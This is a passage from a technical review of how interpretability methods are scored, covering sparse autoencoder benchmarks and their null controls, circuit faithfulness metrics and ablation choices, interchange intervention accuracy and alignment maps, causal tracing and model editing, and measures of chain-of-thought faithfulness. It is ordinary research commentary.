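The paper's own results support the objection for editing. The RAVEL score was 0.562 for a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random directions. It rose to 0.681 when the required similarity was 0.95, to 0.712 at 0.90 and to 0.728 at 0.80. Editing improved as the decoder became freer to learn, so the soft-frozen result doesn't show that random directions are enough. Probing didn't improve in this way, and the completely frozen decoder scored slightly higher on it than the soft-frozen one.

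*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses two further controls to show a different problem with probing. One shuffles the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that each latent has the wrong one. The other replaces the whole SAE with random weights and sets the threshold to keep the usual number of latents active. The table includes sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with many more tasks.

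| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder does not change the first three scores because they depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder baselines could still learn an encoder, so it is unsurprising that they did well on probing and descriptions. The frozen encoder is a fairer null control for these scores, and it did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents having description scores above 0.7.

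All six scores were lower for the fully random SAE, so they respond to training. But a random SAE can still score high, so a reader who assumed that the floor for probing accuracy was 0.5 could take 0.74 as a sign of a fairly good dictionary.

RAVEL can also have a high floor. An edit that does nothing fails to change the target fact but leaves all the others unchanged, so its average score should be about 0.5. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs on Llama 3 8B, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The baselines may have matched the trained SAEs there only because no edit worked well. A destructive edit can score much lower, as in Chanin's table, because it damages the other facts too.

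The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. The present version calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The evidence fits the second conclusion better, because a partly random SAE could score nearly as well as a good one. Other researchers have started to use partly random SAEs as controls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trained SAEs with random decoders on image models and found that they explained less variance than ordinary SAEs in every setting, despite using more latents.

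### Repeated runs and training curves

Chanin also audited the SAEBench scores by repeating them on the same SAE, following them through training, and comparing them with known features. Chanin had contributed to SAEBench and co-wrote *SynthSAEBench*.

| Score | Variation between runs | During training | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | Rises | – |
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | Rises | 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task |
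| RAVEL | 0.2% | Rises | – |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.5% | Rises | – |
| SCR | 3–7% | Falls for two of four SAEs at N = 10, for all four from N = 50 | 0.65 at N = 10, −0.64 at N = 500 |
| TPP | 3–39% | Rises up to N = 10, falls from N = 50 | −0.03 at N = 10, 0.60 at N = 500 |

The second column shows the standard deviation, as a percentage of the average score, when one published SAE is scored five times with different random seeds. For TPP at its usual setting, the standard deviation was 39 per cent of an average of only 0.025, so a single run gives little information. Chanin uses such figures to calculate the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs' scores, which is 0.086 for SCR at N = 500.

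The RAVEL score is steady because it averages two components that vary in opposite directions. One measures whether an edit changes the target fact, and the other measures whether it leaves other facts alone. Each component had a standard deviation of about 0.02, while their average had one of only 0.001, so edits that changed the target fact more must also have disturbed other facts more. An auditor who cares mainly about one component should expect an error of about 0.02.

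For the training curves, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. With N at 500, both SCR and TPP got worse as training continued, which would mean that a barely trained SAE was better than a finished one. This check assumes that training improves the latents. Training certainly improves reconstruction, but the artificial data show that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better latents. The falling curves are therefore grounds for suspicion, and the comparison with known features is needed to tell whether the metrics are flawed or the SAEs got worse.

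Chanin also tested whether the scores can distinguish similar SAEs, using four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds. Of 34 measures, only seven showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded chance: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL. On SCR and TPP at N = 10, and on ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. The variants may be about equally good, but a researcher who ran the benchmark with only one seed would have seen a winner and might have published it as an improvement.

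The scores also agreed more when the SAEs differed more. The average correlation between two scores' rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs in the long training runs and 0.08 for the similar variants. Agreement between scores is therefore weakest as evidence about small design changes, which are what researchers most often want to compare.

### Scores against known features

To test validity as well as reliability, Chanin turned to the artificial model from *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. One measure of their true quality pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the similarities:

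MCC = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where wⱼ is a latent's direction, dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it, and n is the number of pairs. Another measure checks whether latents are active at the same times as their features. The correlations in the audit table are with MCC.

As a positive control, Chanin built a perfect SAE from 4,096 true directions and gave it exactly the right activations. With the usual ten latents zeroed (N = 10), SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A plausible reason is that a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted concept in one latent, so zeroing ten also removes nine others, some of which may carry information the probe uses. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents wouldn't lose these other latents. This could also explain why SCR's correlation with quality falls to −0.64 at N = 500, since the better SAEs would lose more useful latents.

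SCR's correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 isn't robust. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variants of the artificial model, in which features were active more often, less often or with more variable strength. Each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so chance accounts for some of the spread. TPP had no correlation with MCC at N = 10. At N = 500, its correlation with MCC was 0.60, but its correlation with the measure based on timing was −0.49.

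The negative control used features that the SAE had too few latents to learn. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and miss the other 12,288. A score computed on tasks about the missing features shouldn't correlate with how well the SAE learned the common ones. Sparse probing roughly passed, with correlations between −0.41 and 0.23. TPP failed because its correlations were higher on the missing features (0.42 to 0.75) than on the features the SAE could learn (−0.03 to 0.60). SCR wasn't tested this way because the rarer features were hardly ever active together.

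The control is imperfect because many rare features can be active only when a more common one is, so a good latent for "dog" gives some legitimate help in detecting "golden retriever". In two variants where the rare features were more noticeable, sparse probing's correlation on missing features rose to about 0.7. Indirect clues don't explain TPP's result, though, because they shouldn't make a score more informative about missing features than about learned ones.

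Sparse probing did best of the three scores that Chanin could compare with known features, but its results reached a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was over 99 per cent accurate at detecting single features, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Nobody could check automatic descriptions or RAVEL against known features, because descriptions need real text and RAVEL needs a real language model that states facts. Their good results in the audit therefore mostly reflect reliability.

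Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and rates sae-probes the most reliable score. Sae-probes uses 113 data sets, compared with 5 for ordinary sparse probing, and chooses the probe's settings by cross-validation. But the artificial tasks used the simpler kind of probe, so they validate the general approach more than sae-probes itself. Because sae-probes ignores the decoder, a high score isn't evidence that a latent's direction is right, which matters for steering the model with it.

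### Annotated images

Researchers can compare latents with human labels for the concepts in real data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on two image models, using bird photographs with labelled attributes and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, such as a striped belly, they found up to three latents that together were active on the photographs showing it. MATCHScore is the average quality of these matches.

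A latent could match "striped belly" because striped birds tend to sit on a certain kind of branch. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, and checked the results by classifier and by hand. Their second measure is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents for the added attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If replacing a plain belly with a striped one switches on the "striped" latents in 40 per cent of pairs and switches off the "plain" latents in 30 per cent, the score is 0.7.

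Two new measures, MATCHScore and TAPAScore, were tested alongside three older ones with the same null controls, an untrained SAE and random activations. One older score, which measures whether images that were close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. A second, which measures how much the images that activate a latent resemble one another, barely changed. The third failed on images of birds but not on images of everyday scenes. MATCHScore fell clearly under both controls, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

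MATCHScore is biased toward larger dictionaries, which contain more latents that match an attribute by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even so, the corrected score for TopK SAEs on the bird data kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries apparently contained latents that correlated better with the attributes without detecting them better.

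Like localisation scores for saliency maps, both measures reward agreement with human labels, so they give no credit to a latent that represents something the image model uses but nobody annotated.

### Losing to simpler tools

Researchers can also test whether SAEs help with a task, which doesn't require knowing the true features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, propose this as an alternative source of evidence because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. They tested SAEs for probing under difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels, and test data unlike the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with scarce data, noisy labels and shifted test data.

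Chanin cites two further results from 2025. In AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, SAEs did worse than prompting and worse than a direction found by subtracting the average activations on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results on a probing task relevant to safety, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

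If an SAE's latents were the model's own concepts, a probe on them should beat logistic regression when labelled examples are scarce, because it would choose among a limited number of meaningful quantities rather than search all possible directions. Losing to this simple baseline therefore counts against SAEs. The result is less damaging to SAEs as a means of discovery, since they can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, while logistic regression needs labels for a concept someone has already thought of.

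The evidence against the metrics is more indirect. A metric can rank SAEs correctly even if the best of them is worse than logistic regression. This is a flaw in the metric only if people take a high score to mean that an SAE is useful. To test that interpretation, researchers would need to check whether higher-scoring SAEs do better at the task, across many SAEs with different scores. For probing, sae-probes, which grew out of the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, makes the connection directly by scoring SAEs on the task itself. But it compares SAEs with each other, so the top-ranked SAE may still be a worse choice than logistic regression on the raw activations.

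## Scores based on intervening inside the network

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing a network's activations while it runs and measuring the effect on the output. Elazar and colleagues did this by removing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations. Most research on circuits, the subsets of components claimed to produce a behaviour, now relies on this method.

### Patching and ablation

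Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds its output to those numbers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

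1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activations of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Look at the output. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

Ablation aims to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activations to zero, which can take the network far from its normal state. Mean ablation replaces them with their average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces them with the component's activations on a different input. Both methods disturb the network less than zero ablation does, but they remove only the information that varies between inputs.

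If altering a network's activations changes its output, this proves only that the altered activations can affect the output. They may have no such effect in an ordinary run. Interventions seemed likely to avoid the main fault of probes, which can find information that the network never uses, because any change in the output must pass through the network's own weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a predictable change in behaviour would reveal how the network "truly" encodes a feature.

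### The share of behaviour that a circuit recovers

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The best-studied circuit is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small. It is meant to explain how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI).

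The model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. Let d(M) be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one in the full model, and d(C) the same difference when only the circuit is intact. Then

faithfulness = 100% × average d(C) / average d(M)

In Makelov and colleagues' data, d(M) averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A circuit averaging 2.8 would score 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent for their circuit.

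In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit again after making small changes to the method. In the table below, an edge is the connection from one component to a later one. Ablating an edge hides a component's output from one later component, while ablating the component hides its output from all later components.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
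|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The last change can make a large difference to the score. Suppose that d(M) is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while d(C) is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the average d(C) by the average d(M) gives 89 per cent, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 138 per cent.

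Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so an edge-level test at those positions fits their hypothesis best. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This suggests that the circuit left out parts of the model that work against the right answer. Scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. Because of this spread, comparing two circuits by their average scores requires confidence bounds.

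Miller and colleagues examined a small transformer whose correct circuit is known because a tool called Tracr compiled its weights from a written program. At each position in a text, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the network supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge appear essential.

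An earlier study ran three automatic circuit-finding algorithms on this network. The algorithms used resample ablation, but the study graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and graded all three against the circuit that resample ablation requires, which all three recovered perfectly.

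Some of this variation comes from measuring different things, not from measurement error. Mean ablation can show how GPT-2 predicts Mary rather than John, given that it is about to output a name. Zero ablation also brings in the mechanism that makes it predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be optimal only relative to a set of prompts, an ablation method and a metric. This reasonably justifies differences between zero and mean ablation results, but not differences caused by the order of averaging or the number of prompts used to compute a mean, since neither is part of any claim about the model.

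### Testing a circuit against stated hypotheses

A percentage doesn't tell us how faithful is faithful enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the claims that people make about circuits into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better than the other.
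- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge matters more to the circuit than edges from random paths added to it.

The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Those four are the IOI circuit and circuits that continue repeated text (induction), complete Python documentation (docstring) and choose a later year to end a date range (greater-than).

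| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr circuits serve as a positive control. Failure counts less against the other circuits than it seems to, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt therefore fails, while one that recovers nothing on half the prompts and 200 per cent on the other half could pass. A circuit also passes each test unless the data reveal a fault, so passing is easier with a small sample. Shi and colleagues add that the four discovered circuits are far from random subsets of the model, though two of them could lose a fifth of their edges with little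 effect.

### Backups and rival circuits

The IOI circuit's failure on independence means that the rest of GPT-2 still carries some information about the task. One possible reason is redundancy, where several components can do the same job. Suppose that a main head contributes a = 1 to the right answer, and a backup head contributes whatever is missing:

b = max(0, 1 − a), output = a + b

In an ordinary run, the main head contributes a = 1 and the backup head contributes b = 0. If we ablate the main head, a falls to 0, b rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Ablating only the backup also leaves the output at 1. A score based on single ablations would therefore be 0 for each head, even though ablating both reduces the output to 0.

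Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found this behaviour in large language models, where later components became active only after an ablation. GPT-2's IOI circuit also has backup heads. In the example, ablating the main head while holding the backup at its usual value of 0 would reveal the main head's contribution. Ablating heads in groups would also work, but GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to test.

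Redundancy can also allow more than one circuit to explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

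Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so a model that has to use its components for many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

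These counts probably exaggerate the problem, because two circuits may differ only by an edge that does nothing. But choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, and compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that make identical predictions. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know which computation produced a particular output, because even a perfect faithfulness score can't identify that computation.

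### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures whether a network behaves as if it were running a particular algorithm. Take a network that receives four items and decides whether the first pair matches in the same way as the second:

answer = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

One possible algorithm works out first whether the left pair is equal. On the input A, A, B, C, the left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is "false". On D, E, F, F, the left pair is unequal. If we run the algorithm on A, A, B, C but give it the left-pair result from D, E, F, F, both pairs count as unequal and the answer becomes "true". To test the network, a researcher makes the corresponding swap in the activations that are supposed to hold the left-pair result, and checks whether the network also changes its answer to "true". Over many such swaps,

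IIA = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps

Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, searches for the right activations by learning an alignment map φ. The map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. In the original method, φ is linear and essentially rotates the activations. Training adjusts φ so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. DAS therefore directly optimises the quantity that IIA then measures on new examples.

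Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't single out an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

### A pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov and colleagues showed that a search of this kind can find a direction that changes the output when patched but plays no part in ordinary runs. To patch a single direction v, a vector of length 1, one changes the activations h of the current run to

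h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h′ holds the activations from the other run. Their example is a network that simply copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching the third unit changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, changes h to (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5, because the first unit differs between the two runs and patching along the mixed direction turns that difference into a change in the second unit.

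Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the IOI task, where the model uses information about which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this information in the eighth-layer MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. The patches aimed for a reduction above 100 per cent, which means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

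| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. As a control, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. A successful patch in the MLP is therefore not evidence that the MLP has learned to represent the order of the names.

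Geiger and other developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream. Anyone using IIA would have concluded, correctly, that the search had found nothing in the MLP. They also object that the logit measure can register a 50 per cent change when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 starts with much higher odds on the right name, about 33 to 1, and cutting its average logit difference by 46.7 per cent lowers them to between 6 and 7 to 1.

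Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the copying network, the direction for the third unit is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output ignores shortens it to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction looks illusory. The illusory direction gives 2.6 by the same calculation, so it looks better than the correct one. But Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. If we rescale the shortened vectors to that length, both outputs are 5 and the test rejects neither direction.

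The test can't distinguish the two directions in this small network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components, which have different functions.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger effect for facts. Patching one direction could change GPT-2 XL's answer about a landmark, while patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. Wu and colleagues reply that each of these directions came from a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work on any other, and that DAS needs many training examples and a separate test set. The evidence that a dormant pathway can produce a high IIA on new examples is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can shift a model's confidence.

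Both groups found much better alignment in the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because every update to a token passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It also chooses subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, instead of those with the largest effect on the output. That should exclude illusory directions like the one in the example, which depends strongly on the directions around it.

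### Finding a fact and editing it

Causal tracing uses patching to locate facts in a model. It adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(original) − p(noised))

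In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers recovers half of the drop, bringing the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect is 0.5. ROME changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP, in a layer chosen using average tracing effects.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. The researchers took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at various layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success across all the edits, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

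ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the layer explained much less of the variance, an average of 58.5 per cent over all the combinations, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

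Hase and colleagues suggest that where a model carries a fact is a different question from where best to intervene, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong about the first. But their result undermines a common way of validating localisation, which is to edit the suggested component and check that the behaviour changes. If edits succeed almost everywhere, success at the suggested place is very weak evidence that the localisation is correct.

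Dormant pathways may explain why edits succeed at so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits have nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction in the MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the intervention almost completely stopped working. ROME could therefore change a fact through an MLP that has no role in recalling it.

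### Maps that can fit any network

DAS uses a linear alignment map, but the definition of IIA doesn't require one, and there is evidence that networks encode some variables nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues proved that if maps can be nonlinear, then for any algorithm that performs the same task as a network, some alignment map gives perfect IIA. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it.

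These two assumptions help explain the result. Like a powerful probe, a complex enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. It can then convert a swap into whatever activations make the rest of the network produce the required answer, so the researcher attributes the map's computation to the network.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Their nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks, which convert activations to new coordinates and back without loss. On the matching-pairs task, a nonlinear map reached more than 80 per cent IIA on a network with random weights. On the IOI task, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learn the task. With random weights, models of every size reached perfect IIA, although none could do the task. With such maps, IIA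 fails this null control and mostly measures the power of the map.

Even powerful maps sometimes scored poorly. On the matching-pairs task, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map for one algorithm, which first copies an input instead of comparing two. Further experiments suggested that even the nonlinear map was too small. When Sutter and colleagues tested an IOI map on names absent from its training data, IIA was low. Testing with new names can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its examples, although the near-perfect scores on random models came from new sentences with familiar names.

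The usual defence of IIA is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to do much computation themselves. Researchers can test this defence by fitting a linear and a nonlinear map to the same model before training and at several stages during it. If the restriction keeps IIA informative, the linear score should start low and rise as the model learns the task, while the nonlinear score may be high throughout. Sutter and colleagues' results for the largest Pythia model mostly fit this pattern. The model began to learn the IOI task around training step 3,000. The most complex map had near-perfect IIA at every step, whereas the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100 per cent only at the end of training.

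The linear map still sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. A control like Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes could help measure this, and Sutter and colleagues note that a 2024 study has already applied one to causal methods. However, a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses but encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be, and recommend linear maps only where there is independent reason to think the variable is linearly encoded.

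## Scores for the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning

Language models often write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. The steps are in plain language, so people readily treat them as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers that used chain of thought over one year also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Treating it this way is justified only if the written steps reflect what produced the answer.

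A chain of thought is part of a model's computation, because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next ones. But the model's layers also do a lot of computation before each word, and none of that has to appear in the text.

### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and four tests:

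- Early answering cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one sentence and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens replace the whole reasoning with rows of dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the reasoning and lets the model continue.

For the first two, let m(t) be the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer when only a fraction t of the reasoning is intact. The score is the area over that curve:

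∫₀¹ [1 − m(t)] dt

A low score means that the answer was settled early, so the later steps may have been written for a conclusion already reached.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | 68% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
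| OpenBookQA | 82% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 88% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC (Easy) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Across the eight sets, the early answering score correlates at about −0.94 with accuracy without reasoning, so it closely follows how easy the questions are for the model. Lanham and colleagues also found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets, and concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. But the larger model may have been able to answer more of the questions without reasoning.

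A model that doesn't need its written reasoning can still describe its computation correctly. Suppose it adds 17 and 25 in its layers by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, and then writes down those steps. Deleting the text doesn't change the answer, so a test that looks for such a change gives a correct explanation the worst possible score. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the fact may be faithful. A model also scores lower if it notices and corrects a mistake inserted into its reasoning. Scores can also be too high, because the last steps almost always state the answer and the model may copy it from there without using the earlier steps, as with label leakage in other explanations.

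Lanham and colleagues used the filler test to see whether the dots raised accuracy, which would have suggested that the model benefits from extra computation it doesn't write down. They found no gain. Later researchers instead used the test to count how often the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning. *CASE* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning more faithful, still measures its gains partly in this way. A model can score as more faithful on this measure just by getting worse at answering without its reasoning.

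### Accuracy and favourite letters

For their comparison of model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper score, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning:

U = share of questions where answer without reasoning = answer with reasoning

A high U counts as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) computed U for three other families of models. In the Pythia DPO family, U first fell and then rose as the models grew, much as Lanham and colleagues had found. But the smallest models couldn't do the tasks and tended to favour particular letters. A model that always answers (A) gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it is scored as completely unfaithful whatever reasoning it writes.

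To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model, without reasoning, chose the same letter as before. Calling that share N, they defined

normalised U = U / N

Before the correction, U had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Afterwards, R² was 0.740, and more accurate models scored as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues concluded that how often answers change is a poor measure of faithfulness.

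The second figure probably overstates the problem, because N itself depends on accuracy. Take two models that never change their answers, so that U is 1 for both, and questions with four options. The first model always chooses (A), which makes N equal to 1 and the normalised score 1. The second always knows the right answer, and shuffling leaves that answer at the same letter a quarter of the time. Its N is 0.25 and its normalised score is 4. The division has created a fourfold difference that has nothing to do with reasoning. (Since N can't exceed 1, the division never lowers a score. The drop that Bentham and colleagues report for weak models must be relative to stronger ones.)

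The first figure may understate the problem. If weak models score high because they tend to pick one answer letter and strong models score high because they answer correctly, the relationship is V-shaped and a straight-line fit will miss it. The results for the eight question sets, which involve no normalisation, are better evidence that accuracy affects such scores.

### Consistency between outputs

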